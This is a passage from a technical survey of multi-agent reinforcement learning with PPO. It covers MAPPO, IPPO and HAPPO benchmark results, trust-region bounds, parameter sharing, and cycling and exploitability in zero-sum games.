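| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84% | 83% | 83% | 75% | 97% |

MAPPO and IPPO did at least as well as QMix on most maps, including the easy ones, where all the methods won nearly every battle. RODE learned faster on some maps, such as MMM2. Its lead over MAPPO on 3s5z_vs_3s6z is less certain, because the standard deviation between runs was 36 percentage points for MAPPO and 25 for RODE.

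The football tasks were short drills in which a team tries to score against scripted opponents. After equal amounts of training, PPO scored in 77% of hard counterattacks and QMix in 3%. These results don't show whether a centralised critic helps, because every player observes the whole pitch, which makes IPPO and MAPPO identical.

Hanabi is a better test of the critic. In this cooperative game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints, and the maximum score is 25. MAPPO's critic also received the player's own cards as input. With two players this made no real difference, as IPPO averaged 24.0 and MAPPO 23.9. With five players, MAPPO averaged 23.0 and IPPO 20.8, while the two off-policy methods scored 22.1 and 21.3. The critic has more hidden causes to account for in a larger team, which probably explains why global information helped more there. All the methods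 needed a lot of data in this game, with runs of up to ten billion steps, but PPO needed no more than the others.

### The five practical factors

PPO's usual single-agent settings often work badly in teams. Yu and colleagues identified five factors that had a large effect on MAPPO.

MAPPO normalises the returns its critic learns to predict, because they can change drastically as a team improves. In one particle task they range from below −200 to 0. MAPPO subtracts a running average from each target and divides by a running standard deviation, so with an average of −100 and a standard deviation of 50, a return of −50 becomes 1. It converts the critic's predictions back to the original scale before calculating advantages. Value normalisation was critical in the particle task, helped on several StarCraft maps and never hurt performance.

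The simplest global input for a centralised critic joins all the agents' observations. This did badly on maps with many units, where the input becomes very long. StarCraft's summary of the battle did better, but it omits facts about the individual agent, such as which actions are available to it, and results suffered on the harder maps. Combining the summary with the agent's own observation worked well, and removing duplicated information helped a little more on a few maps. Poor inputs may partly explain why the early centralised critics did worse than IPPO.

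When training a single robot, engineers commonly split each batch into 32 or 64 portions and go through it tens of times. Ten passes over 32 portions make 320 updates. On hard tasks, MAPPO did best with only five or ten updates, one for each pass over the undivided batch. Fifteen passes consistently led to worse policies on the StarCraft maps tested, though they sped up learning on two easy particle tasks. Leaving the batch whole gave the best result on 22 of 23 StarCraft maps, and splitting it into four made MAPPO fail on all the maps selected for that comparison.

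A clip range of ε = 0.05 slowed learning on some maps but gave consistently high and stable final results. Values of 0.2 and above often led to worse policies. The recommended range is therefore below 0.2, the value that had worked best for single simulated robots in 2017. This is not a strict rule, since Schroeder de Witt and colleagues got their StarCraft results with 0.2.

Below a critical batch size, which depended on the task, MAPPO performed poorly, presumably because its gradient estimates were too noisy. Above that size, extra data brought little improvement and made learning less efficient.

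Yu and colleagues suggest that fewer passes and tighter clipping help because they limit how much each agent's policy changes, so the other agents face a more stable environment. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Moalla and colleagues found that extra passes also hastened collapse in PPO agents that trained alone, so the effect on teammates may be only part of the explanation.

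### Were the StarCraft maps a good test?

On many SMAC maps, a team can win with almost no information about the battle. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies that received only the time step and the agent's identity. On four maps, including 3s5z, these MAPPO policies did as well as ones with normal observations, because the battles started the same way each time, so the agents could replay a fixed sequence of moves. However, such policies could not learn to play well on 6h_vs_8z, corridor, 3s5z_vs_3s6z or 5m_vs_6m. Memorised moves therefore don't explain MAPPO's large lead over QMix on 6h_vs_8z.

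Ellis and colleagues then built SMACv2, which randomises the units and their starting positions. After 10 million steps, QMix was generally ahead of MAPPO. Its lead was wide on two maps, but final scores were similar on the others, and MAPPO was still improving on several of the larger maps. MAPPO and IPPO scored nearly the same, so the centralised critic added little. Small differences are unreliable with three runs per method, but PPO's earlier advantage over QMix did not reappear.

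More recently, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined what good scores on cooperative benchmarks show about the agents. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, they trained IPPO and MAPPO on 37 tasks, with and without a memory of past observations. If hidden information matters, agents should benefit from this memory. It improved scores in only 16 of the 37 tasks. It helped in all 12 StarCraft-style battles, but not in Hanabi or any of the 16 layouts of the cooking game Overcooked.

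The Hanabi result is probably a failure of the agents, since remembering hints helps in that game. Tessera and colleagues caution that their measurements describe the policies PPO learned, which may not use everything a task offers. Either way, a team can score well on these benchmarks without the reasoning about hidden information that the tasks were meant to require.

### Do PPO variants still lead?

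By 2026, newer methods outperformed plain MAPPO in many published comparisons. *MAGIC* (2026) reports an average win rate of 86% for its own method on five SMAC maps and one SMACv2 map, compared with 73% for MAPPO and 65% for QMix. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that methods that store and reuse successful experience learned much faster than MAPPO on three SMAC maps. Some of the new methods extend MAPPO, such as the one in *GRASP* (2026), which beat the plain version on StarCraft.

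Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same algorithm on the same map:

| Map | MAPPO, Yu and colleagues | MAPPO, *MAGIC* | QMix, Yu and colleagues | QMix, *MAGIC* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6h_vs_8z | 88% | 71% | 9% | 59% |
| corridor | 100% | 55% | 84% | 48% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 89% | 91% | 76% | 79% |

MAPPO's lead over QMix on 6h_vs_8z shrinks from 79 points to 13. Differences in training length, software and tuning could all contribute. Researchers also have more reason to tune their own new method than the methods they compare it with, so a new method's 13-point lead over MAPPO is weaker evidence than it looks.

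Researchers who write benchmark papers have less reason to favour one algorithm, and their results are mixed. In *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator, both PPO variants did well in most scenarios, and IPPO beat MAPPO in three of them. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that many methods that score highest on StarCraft and football may do worse than standard baselines on other cooperative tasks, such as simulated warehouse tasks.

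The value of a centralised critic depends on the task. In *CoRe-MARL* (2026), agents redistribute resources between centres in a network, and one centre's needs affect what the others should do. MAPPO's average reward at the end of training was −5.7, while IPPO's was −17.8. IPPO did better in some *TABX* scenarios, possibly because the centralised critic had more information than it could use well and made misleading predictions.

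Yu and colleagues tested only discrete actions and mostly identical agents, which suit parameter sharing. Le and Ta (2026), in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, gave each agent its own network and included continuous-control tasks in which each agent moves some of a robot's joints. Their method, which updates the agents one after another, outperformed MAPPO overall on these tasks. On StarCraft, MAPPO was slightly ahead with 27 identical marines but fell behind on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where the team has two kinds of unit.

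PPO variants therefore no longer have the best scores on the standard cooperative benchmarks, but they remain strong baselines that are simple to run. New methods are still expected to beat MAPPO, and researchers still choose it when they are studying something other than the learning algorithm, as *GARDEN* did in October 2026.

### Teams of language models

*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) used multi-agent PPO to train language models to solve problems by discussion. Each model answers a question, reads the others' answers and revises its own over several turns, and a majority vote decides the final answer. A separate network scores each answer by its estimated probability of being correct. A model's reward combines the score of its present answer with the scores of all the models' later answers, so the models' rewards partly overlap.

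In one test, the team trained the models on logical inference and then gave three of them school mathematics problems to discuss. Without the training, discussion lowered the group's accuracy from 67.7% in the first turn to 64.0% in the third. With the training, accuracy rose from 67.7% to 72.0%. The models seem to have learned to use each other's answers, since training on a task barely changed how well they did on it alone. On mathematics, the original model scored 60.9% by itself, and the trained versions scored 60.4% and 61.1%. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

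Later work on language-model teams keeps only some parts of MAPPO. Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, use a centralised critic but no clipping. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, train up to nine agents that share one network and receive one team advantage. They cite the success of IPPO and MAPPO with a plain team reward as a precedent, although their own algorithm is not PPO. On a benchmark of olympiad-level proofs, the trained model scored 39.0% when working as a team with up to eight specialists and 23.8% as a single agent. Much of the benefit of using a team came from the extra computation. Across 12 benchmarks, a single agent allowed to write as much text as the whole team recovered about four-fifths of the team's gain, but took roughly three times as long.

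## Why updating all agents at once can make a team worse

MAPPO and IPPO update all the agents from one batch, using advantages that measure how well each agent's actions worked alongside its teammates' old policies. Two policy changes that would each help the team if made alone can therefore hurt it when made together.

*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a small game. Two agents each draw a number from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the team's reward is the product of the two numbers. Agent 1's mean starts at −0.25 and agent 2's at 0.25. The draws are independent, so the expected reward is the product of the means, about −0.06.

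As in TRPO, the KL divergence between an agent's old and new policies may not exceed a limit, here 0.5. For these Gaussians the divergence is half the squared distance between the means, so each mean may move by up to 1. Agent 2's mean is positive, so agent 1 gains by raising its own mean to 0.75. Agent 1's mean is negative, so agent 2 gains by lowering its own to −0.75. The table gives the outcomes:

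| Update | Agent 1's mean | Agent 2's mean | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Agent 1 only | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Agent 2 only | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.19 |
| Both at once | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.56 |
| Agent 1, then agent 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.94 |

In the last row, agent 2 responds to agent 1's new mean, which is positive, so it moves up instead of down. Repeating the simultaneous update doesn't help. If both agents always take the largest step allowed, the second update returns both means to their starting points, and the team alternates between −0.06 and −0.56.

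The size of the step matters as well as the timing. If both agents move by a distance d at once, the expected reward changes by 0.5d − d². The first term is the sum of what each agent would gain by moving alone, and the second is the loss from moving together. The change is positive when d is below 0.5, which corresponds to a KL limit of 0.125. A team can therefore avoid lowering its expected reward by taking turns or by taking smaller steps, and researchers have developed a theory for each approach.

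### Taking turns

Kuba and colleagues begin by splitting the advantage of a joint action into one term per agent:

A(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(s, a₁, …, aₙ).

The term Aₘ is the change in expected return when agent m's action becomes known, given the actions of the agents before it, while the agents after it follow their usual policies. Because each term is a difference between two expected returns, the intermediate returns cancel when the terms are added. The result holds for any cooperative game and doesn't need a restriction like QMix's on how the agents' values combine.

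In the earlier example of two soldiers, the team earns 10 if both attack, −10 if only one does and 0 if neither does. If each attacks half the time, the team averages −2.5. If soldier 1 attacks, the average rises to 0, so that attack has an advantage of 2.5. If soldier 2 then attacks too, the team is certain to earn 10, so the second attack has an advantage of 10. The two advantages add up to 12.5, the difference between 10 and the original average of −2.5. If soldier 1 had stayed back, the average would have been −5, and an attack by soldier 2 would have lowered it to −10. The advantage of soldier 2's attack is therefore 10 or −5, depending on what soldier 1 did.

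Combining this decomposition with TRPO's bound gives a guarantee for the whole team:

J(new) ≥ J(old) + Σ [Lₘ − C·Dₘ].

Here J is the team's expected return, and the sum runs over the agents in the order in which they update. Lₘ is the estimated gain from agent m's new policy, given the new policies of the agents before it. Dₘ is the largest KL divergence between agent m's old and new policies in any state, and C is a constant that depends on γ and the largest advantage. An agent's term is zero if it keeps its old policy, so if each agent in turn chooses the policy that maximises its own term, no term is negative and J cannot decrease.

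Kuba and colleagues also prove that if the agents update in a random order each round, any joint policy the process converges to is a Nash equilibrium. This guarantee is limited because an equilibrium can be a poor outcome.

Their practical algorithm, heterogeneous-agent PPO (HAPPO), works as follows:

1. Run all the current policies to collect a batch, and estimate the team's advantage at every step with GAE and a centralised critic.
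2. Put the agents in a random order.
3. Update the first agent with PPO's clipped objective and the team advantages.
4. Multiply the advantage of each sample by the first agent's probability ratio for the action it took, and update the second agent with the result. Continue in the same way, so that each agent's advantages carry the ratios of all the agents before it.
5. Train the critic on the batch and discard the batch.

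The multiplication in step 4 makes the old batch resemble one that the updated agents would have produced. In the Gaussian game, after agent 1's mean has moved to 0.75, a sample in which agent 1 drew 1 counts 2.12 times as much as before, and one in which it drew −1 counts 0.29 times as much. Agent 2 therefore learns mainly from rounds in which agent 1 drew a positive number, and in those rounds agent 2 is rewarded for drawing a positive number too.

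A sister algorithm, HATRPO, updates agents in the same sequence but uses TRPO for each update, with a limit on the agent's average KL divergence. The guarantee does not fully hold for either algorithm, because the theorem requires exact advantages and a penalty on the largest divergence in any state. Both algorithms estimate the advantages from samples, and HATRPO replaces the penalty with the limit on average divergence, while HAPPO uses clipping instead.

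### How taking turns compares with MAPPO

HATRPO, HAPPO and MAPPO all reached a 100% win rate on three StarCraft maps, and Kuba and colleagues concluded that the maps were too easy to reveal differences between the methods. They found larger differences on Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a benchmark that divides a simulated robot among several agents, each controlling a part such as a leg. In tasks with up to 17 agents, HATRPO and HAPPO beat IPPO, MAPPO and MADDPG throughout, and HATRPO's lead grew with the number of agents. HATRPO also beat HAPPO on almost every task.

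The methods in this comparison differ in more than the timing of their updates. MAPPO and IPPO shared one policy network among all the body parts, while HATRPO and HAPPO gave each agent its own. HATRPO still outperformed versions of MAPPO and IPPO with separate networks in a smaller comparison. However, its KL limit varied by task, from 0.0001 to 0.001, while all the PPO methods used the same learning rate and a clip range of 0.2 on every task. Yu, Velu and colleagues had recommended a range below 0.2 for MAPPO, so a better-tuned MAPPO might have come closer to HATRPO's results.

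The random order may matter less than the theory implies. Le and Ta saw little difference between fixed and random orders for HAPPO on two simulated robots. But in tests of HATRPO with two and six agents, a fixed order lowered the final score, especially with six.

### Noise in the product of ratios

Agents late in the order pay a price for step 4, because their advantages carry a long product of ratios. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, give the variance of such a product when the agents choose their actions independently:

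Var(ρ₁ρ₂…ρₖ) = (1 + v₁)(1 + v₂)…(1 + vₖ) − 1,

where vⱼ is the variance of agent j's ratio. If each ratio has a variance of 0.25, the product of five has a variance of about 2.1 and the product of sixteen has one of 34.5. When Le and Ta trained HAPPO on a humanoid with 17 agents, the variance of the reweighted advantages exceeded a million at its worst. The random order spreads this noise among the agents over time but does not reduce it.

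To remedy this, Le and Ta cap the product at 1. Earlier agents' updates can then lower a sample's weight but never raise it above 1, so the variance no longer grows with the size of the team. The cap also introduces a bias. In the Gaussian game, the slope that pushes agent 2's mean upwards after agent 1's move falls from 0.75 to about 0.15. The slope still has the right sign but understates how much agent 2 stands to gain.

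The capped version of HATRPO beat the original on all nine robot tasks and all three StarCraft maps. Capped HAPPO also avoided the original's instability on 27m_vs_30m, the map with 27 marines. To increase the noise, Le and Ta then cut the number of parallel simulators. Capped HAPPO beat the original on five of six tasks with half as many simulators, and on four with a quarter as many. If noise were the whole explanation, the capped version should have won more often as the data shrank. Le and Ta also point out that exponential growth is the worst case and that noisy updates sometimes help agents explore.

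Zhao and Li go further and conclude that an agent's update should not include its teammates' ratios at all. They recommend putting information about teammates into the advantage, as MAPPO does by pairing a team advantage with each agent's own ratio. They prove that the two approaches give the same expected gradient before any policy has changed, provided the advantages have suitable weights. Once the policies change, the product of ratios is noisier. In a synthetic game with 20 agents, it raised the variance of the gradient by a factor of up to nine.

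This argument applies to methods in which all agents optimise a joint ratio at the same time, so it does not rule out HAPPO's sequential updates. The two gradients are equal only at the starting point, where every ratio is 1. In the Gaussian game, agent 2's difficulty begins when agent 1 moves. MAPPO avoids the noise there by leaving out the correction that agent 2 needs.

### Limiting the team's total change

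A rival explanation is that MAPPO doesn't need that correction if the steps are small enough. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2023) argues that clipping each agent's ratio separately works because it limits the total change in all the agents' policies. This total grows as agents are added, so the clip range should shrink.

Suppose five agents each raise the probability of their recorded action by 20%, the limit of the usual clip range. Each change is an ordinary PPO update, but together they multiply the probability of the joint action by 1.2⁵, or about 2.49. With 27 agents, the factor would be about 137. A clip range of 0.05 reduces these figures to 1.28 and 3.73.

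Sun and colleagues tested the idea on StarCraft. With a fixed clip range of 0.1, the policy change summed over agents grew almost in proportion to team size. A range of 0.1 gave better returns than wider ranges on four maps. With ranges of 0.5 and 1.0, learning soon stalled, especially on maps with 10 and 27 agents. Even smaller ranges, between 0.03 and 0.08, worked better on those two maps, but a range of 0.01 was too small for teams of five and eight to improve much. IPPO and MAPPO also performed about equally well on four maps, so Sun and colleagues suggested that limiting policy changes matters more than the type of critic.

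These results fit the theory and the advice of Yu, Velu and colleagues to clip more tightly in teams. But the maps also differ in units and difficulty. A stricter test would add agents to an otherwise unchanged task.

The team also compared separate clipping with clipping the joint ratio, the product of all the agents' ratios. Joint clipping did better at the same clip range, even with 27 agents, and its lead was larger at a range of 0.5. This result supports the idea that the total change is what matters, because the same range is a much tighter limit when applied to the product. It also seems to conflict with Zhao and Li's advice to avoid joint ratios. Clipping may remove enough of the noise on these maps to make the joint ratio useful, although Zhao and Li expect clipping to widen the gap.

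Sun and colleagues suspect that dividing the allowed change equally among the agents is wasteful. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (2025) similarly criticises HATRPO, whose uniform KL limit can hold back agents that have a lot to learn while others barely use their share. Two variants, HATRPO-G and HATRPO-W, divide a joint limit unevenly so that some agents can take larger steps.

Clipping also enforces limits only loosely. On a map with five agents, Sun and colleagues saw ratios above 1.2 with a clip range of 0.1, and up to 1.6 with a range of 0.3. As with a single learner, a clipped sample does nothing to move the policy back towards the old one. Wijesundara, Baisero and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, expect this to matter more in teams, because teammates' exploration makes the advantages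 noisier, which produces more extreme ratios.

The new method replaces clipping with a penalty proportional to ρ + 1/ρ − 2, where ρ is the agent's own ratio. The penalty is zero when the ratio is 1 and has the same value at 2 as at 1/2. It grows without limit as the ratio approaches zero, so one bad result caused by a teammate cannot make eliminating an action worthwhile. Over 47 tasks in eight environments, the method matched or beat MAPPO in each environment's overall results.

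### Does the guarantee hold?

Sun and colleagues support their account with a theorem, which they present as a guarantee that IPPO and MAPPO will improve if the total policy change is small enough. For a team of N agents, it gives the change in an agent's expected return as

J(new) − J(old) ≥ [U − 2Nγξα / (1 − γ)] / (1 − γ).

U is the estimated gain summed over all the agents' updates, and ξ is the largest absolute advantage. The total policy change, α, is TRPO's measure summed over the agents, using the average over states instead of the maximum.

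For the theorem to promise an improvement, U has to exceed the penalty. But U has a ceiling. Moving a small amount of probability from the worst action to the best gains at most 2ξ times that amount, so U cannot be more than 2ξα. The right-hand side is therefore at most

2ξα[1 − Nγ / (1 − γ)] / (1 − γ),

which is positive only if γ is less than 1/(N + 1). For five agents, that means a γ below 1/6, which would make them extremely short-sighted. With the usual γ of 0.99, the penalty for five agents is 495 times the largest possible gain. Smaller steps don't help, because the gain and the penalty shrink at the same rate.

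TRPO's penalty shrinks faster, with α², as the table shows for γ = 0.99, in multiples of the largest advantage:

| Policy change α | Largest possible gain | TRPO's penalty, one agent | Sun and colleagues' penalty, five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 396 | 9,900 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 3.96 | 990 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 99 |

The problem comes from one step in the proof. The penalty covers the error from estimating the gain using the states that the old policies visit. That error is at most the shift in visited states multiplied by the largest gain or loss that an agent's new action probabilities can cause in any one state. Both factors shrink as the policies change less. The proof keeps α in the first factor but replaces the second with the constant ξ, which does not shrink. If the rest of the proof is sound, keeping the second factor's dependence on policy change would give a quadratic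 penalty like TRPO's.

Small simultaneous updates can therefore still improve a team, though the published theorem does not prove this. In the Gaussian game, the harm from moving together is d² and the separate gains add up to 0.5d, so small simultaneous steps help. Le and Ta also prove a bound for their capped updates in which the penalties are products of two policy changes, so the bound can guarantee an improvement when the steps are small.

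Even a corrected bound would not justify the clip ranges that work in practice. With a penalty like TRPO's, the limit of about 0.005 on policy change would apply to the whole team, which leaves 0.001 for each of five agents. The theory can explain why larger teams need smaller steps, but researchers still have to find the best clip range by experiment.

### One network for several agents

Kuba and colleagues also object to parameter sharing. In their example, an even number of agents each choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The team receives a reward of 1 if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the reverse, and nothing otherwise. Agents with separate policies can get the reward every time if one half always chooses 0 and the other half always chooses 1.

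Now suppose that all the agents share one policy and receive the same observation. Each then chooses 0 with the same probability p, and the expected reward is

2pⁿᐟ²(1 − p)ⁿᐟ².

This is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 2/2ⁿ. A shared policy therefore earns at most 1/8 of the optimum with four agents and 1/512 with ten, however well it is trained.

The limit disappears if the network's input includes the agent's identity. The network can then learn to choose action 0 for agents 1 and 2 and action 1 for agents 3 and 4, which earns the full reward. Any other reliable difference between the agents' observations, such as their positions, would also remove the limit, because it comes from giving a shared network identical inputs. Agents that share a network can therefore still divide labour, and OpenAI Five used one network for all five of its players.

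Different roles can be hard to learn even when a shared network can represent them, because an update based on one agent's experience changes weights that the others also use. This is a particular problem for methods that update agents one at a time. *Improving monotonic optimization in heterogeneous multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the case where only some agents share a network. Updating the first agent in a group that shares a network also changes the rest of the group before their turns. HAPPO then calculates their ratios from policies that have already shifted, and passes the error on to later agents.

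Le and Ta tried HAPPO with full sharing on three StarCraft maps, alternating between the agents during each round of updates to limit this interference. Its results varied more between runs than those of any other method they tested, and in some runs on MMM2 the agents never learned to play well. Capping the product of ratios made training much more stable.

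## Cycling and exploitability in zero-sum games

When one player in a zero-sum game improves, the other's best reply changes, so two players who both follow their gradients can circle an equilibrium without ever reaching it. Smaller steps can keep teammates from hurting each other when they update at the same time, but they are not enough to prevent cycling between opponents.

The simplest case is matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the choices match and loses one if they differ. Let x be player 1's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and let y be the same quantity for player 2. Player 1's expected payoff is then xy, and player 2's is −xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where both players choose heads and tails with equal probability. The exploitability of any pair of policies is (|x| + |y|) / 2.

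### Circling an equilibrium

A policy-gradient step moves each bias in the direction that raises that player's payoff. The slope of xy with respect to x is y, and the slope of −xy with respect to y is −x. If both players take a step of size h at once, the new biases are

x′ = x + hy and y′ = y − hx.

Squaring both equations and adding them gives x′² + y′² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²), because the terms in xy cancel. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + h², so play spirals outwards. The growth stops only when the biases reach their limits of ±1, and the players then keep circling at that distance.

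Smaller steps slow the spiral, but it still moves outwards. One circuit takes about 2π/h steps and multiplies the distance by about e^(πh). With h = 0.1, that is 63 steps and a factor of 1.37. With h = 0.01, it is 628 steps and a factor of 1.03, so the path is almost a circle. PPO's clipping only restrains the size of the steps, so it can't make play converge here.

What does help is a pull towards the even mix. With a pull of strength a, the updates become

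x′ = x + h(y − ax) and y′ = y − h(x + ay),

and each step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − ha)² + h². Play converges when this factor is below 1, which is the case when h is less than 2a / (1 + a²). An entropy bonus with weight a supplies almost exactly this pull, since the entropy of a policy close to the even mix is about log 2 − x²/2, and the slope of that is −x.

The table follows both versions for four steps, with h = 0.5 and a pull of either 0 or 0.5:

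| Step | x, y without pull | Squared distance | x, y with pull | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40, 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.40, 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.40, −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30, −0.20 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.30, −0.40 | 0.25 | 0.13, −0.30 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.10, −0.55 | 0.31 | −0.06, −0.29 | 0.09 |
| 4 | −0.18, −0.60 | 0.39 | −0.19, −0.19 | 0.07 |

The pull is harmless in matching pennies because the equilibrium is the even mix. Most games have a different equilibrium, and the pull then moves the point where play settles away from it. Suppose the stake is 1.5 points when player 1 chooses tails and 0.5 when player 1 chooses heads. At equilibrium, player 1 plays heads 75% of the time and player 2 mixes evenly. With a = 0.2, play settles where player 1 plays heads 74% of the time and player 2 does so 55% of the time, which has an exploitability of 0.034. Reducing a to 0.02 lowers the exploitability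 to 0.003, but the largest step size at which play still converges falls from 0.38 to 0.04. A more accurate result therefore requires both a weaker pull and smaller steps.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Magnetic mirror descent (MMD), an algorithm from 2023, combines a pull with a limit on step size. As Rudolph and colleagues write it, the new policy is the π that maximises

E[q(A)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ),

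where q(A) is the value of an action A drawn from π, πₜ is the current policy, and ρ is a fixed policy known as the magnet. The constant α sets the strength of the pull towards the magnet, and η sets the step size.

Suppose heads stays worth 0.2 more than tails for many updates. With only the first and third terms, the probability of heads would approach 1. With an even mix as the magnet and α = 0.1, it levels off at 0.88, where the odds of heads are e^(0.2/0.1), or 7.4 to 1.

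PPO has a counterpart to each term:

| Term in MMD | Purpose | Counterpart in PPO |
|---|---|---|
| E[q(A)] | Raises the expected return | Probability ratio times advantage |
| −α KL(π, ρ) | Pulls the policy towards the magnet | Entropy bonus |
| −(1/η) KL(π, πₜ) | Keeps the new policy near the old one | Clipping |

With a uniform magnet and n actions, KL(π, ρ) equals log n minus the entropy of π, so the second term and the entropy bonus differ only by a constant. The third pair, the KL penalty and clipping, is less alike. The penalty grows as the policy moves away and keeps pulling it back, whereas clipping only stops a sample from pushing the policy further. Rudolph and colleagues think this difference matters when a program stores an exact policy for every situation, but doubt that it matters much for neural networks. They implemented MMD by adding a KL penalty to the loss in their PPO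 program.

### Three older remedies

Game theorists had found ways to deal with cycling long before PPO, and for years most researchers adapted those methods to neural networks instead of using plain policy gradients.

*Fictitious play*, from 1951, relies on the average of a cycle, which can lie near the equilibrium even when no point on the cycle does. In each round, a player computes a best response to the average of all the earlier policies. An agent plays the average by picking one of its earlier policies at random before each game and using it until the end. In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of the average falls to zero, but the fall can be slow. Rudolph and colleagues ran an exact version on a form of noughts and crosses with hidden moves, and the average policy's exploitability was still 0.10 after 512 rounds. With neural networks, each round requires a complete reinforcement-learning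 run.

*Double oracle*, from 2003, keeps a list of policies and treats the choice among them as a small game. It solves that game, finds a best response to the solution, adds that response to the list and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, a list that starts with "always rock" gains "always paper". The solution with these two policies is to play only paper, so the next addition is "always scissors". The solution is then an even mix of all three, which no policy beats, and the method stops. Large games can need many additions, each of which requires a full training run.

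*Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), from 2007, does not require computing best responses. For each action in each situation, it records a regret, which is how much better that action would have done than what the player did. In the usual version, the player then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. A player who loses one round by playing rock against paper has a regret of 1 for paper, which would have drawn, and 2 for scissors, which would have won, so they next play paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If both players do this in every situation, with suitable weights, their average policies converge to an equilibrium. On the same hidden-move game, a variant of CFR reached an exploitability of 0.0004 in 512 iterations. CFR is harder to combine with neural networks, however. The most direct way reweights whole games by how likely each sequence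 of moves was, which makes the training signal very noisy in long games.

Plain policy gradients had a poor record. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, for 100,000 games with a library's default settings. In Leduc poker, a toy version with few cards, the trained agent had an exploitability of 2.39, slightly worse than the 2.37 of a random agent. In a small version of Liar's Dice, the figures were 0.79 and 0.78. Yet the agent lost only 0.72 per game to a strong CFR player in Leduc poker, which made it look better than it was. Timbers and colleagues warn against judging agents only by matches, because an equilibrium-like player does not try to exploit its opponent's weaknesses.

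### Seven algorithms on five games

A2C's failure leaves open whether policy gradients are unsuitable for such games or just badly tuned. To find out, Rudolph and colleagues wrote fast programs for five games that are large enough to be realistic but small enough for a computer to find the exact best response. One is Liar's Dice, in which each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice and the players bid on the combined result. The other four hide the opponent's moves. They are a classical and an "abrupt" version of both noughts and crosses and 3 × 3 Hex, a game of connecting opposite edges. A player who tries an occupied cell must choose another in the classical version, but loses the turn in the abrupt one. Each of the five games has 6 million to 27 million information states, which are the situations a player can distinguish, compared with 936 in Leduc poker.

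The team compared three standard policy-gradient methods with four game-theoretic ones. For each algorithm on each game, it tried 50 combinations of settings, with three runs of 10 million steps per combination. It generated the combinations by multiplying most default values by random powers of two between 1/8 and 8. For PPO, the defaults included a clip range of 0.1, an entropy weight of 0.05 and four passes over each batch. This first stage took 5,250 runs. The team then gave the five best combinations for each algorithm and game ten fresh runs each, another 1,750 runs, so that a lucky run in the first stage could not decide the result.

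| Algorithm | Basis | Exploitability in the final runs |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy gradient | Among the lowest |
| Phasic policy gradient (PPG) | Variant of PPO | Roughly level with PPO |
| MMD | PPO with a KL penalty | Roughly level with PPO |
| Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) | Policy gradient with a different pull | Close in a few cases, usually worse |
| Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) | Fictitious play | Close in a few cases, usually worse |
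| Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) | Double oracle | Poor, with occasional successes in classical Hex |
| ESCHER | CFR | Poor in every game |

Matches between the trained agents produced much the same ranking. Exploitability in these games runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the worst-case opponent always wins. In each of the four board games, at least half of the PSRO settings finished at 0.98 or above. MMD, which performed about as well as PPO, had an estimated exploitability of 0.14 in classical noughts and crosses and 0.20 in abrupt Hex after 10 million steps. These are decent scores for a neural network, but far above the 0.0004 that exact CFR reached in classical noughts and crosses. PPO is the wrong choice for a game small enough to store a policy for every situation, but it has the advantage of still working in games too large for that.

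### The size of the entropy bonus

Averaged over all the games, the standard policy-gradient methods did best with entropy weights between 0.05 and 0.2. The defaults for PPO in seven popular software libraries lie between 0 and 0.01. An experimenter who ran PPO with one of these defaults would probably have seen it do badly, and might have blamed the algorithm rather than the setting. The matching pennies calculation suggests that PPO does badly at a low entropy weight because only very small steps then move the players towards equilibrium.

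A strong entropy bonus also helped in Big 2, a card game in which four players race to get rid of their cards. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) trained PPO in self-play and tested it against three copies of a hand-written program, where an equal player would win 25% of games. The agent won 37.1% of games with no entropy bonus, 43.5% with a weight of 0.05, and 39.7% with a weight of 0.10. Without the bonus, its most likely move often had a probability above 90%, even when several moves were reasonable. Each figure comes from a single training run and 1,000 test games, so the gap between the 0.05 and 0.10 weights may be chance. Beating fixed programs also doesn't show that an agent is hard to exploit.

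### How far the comparison goes

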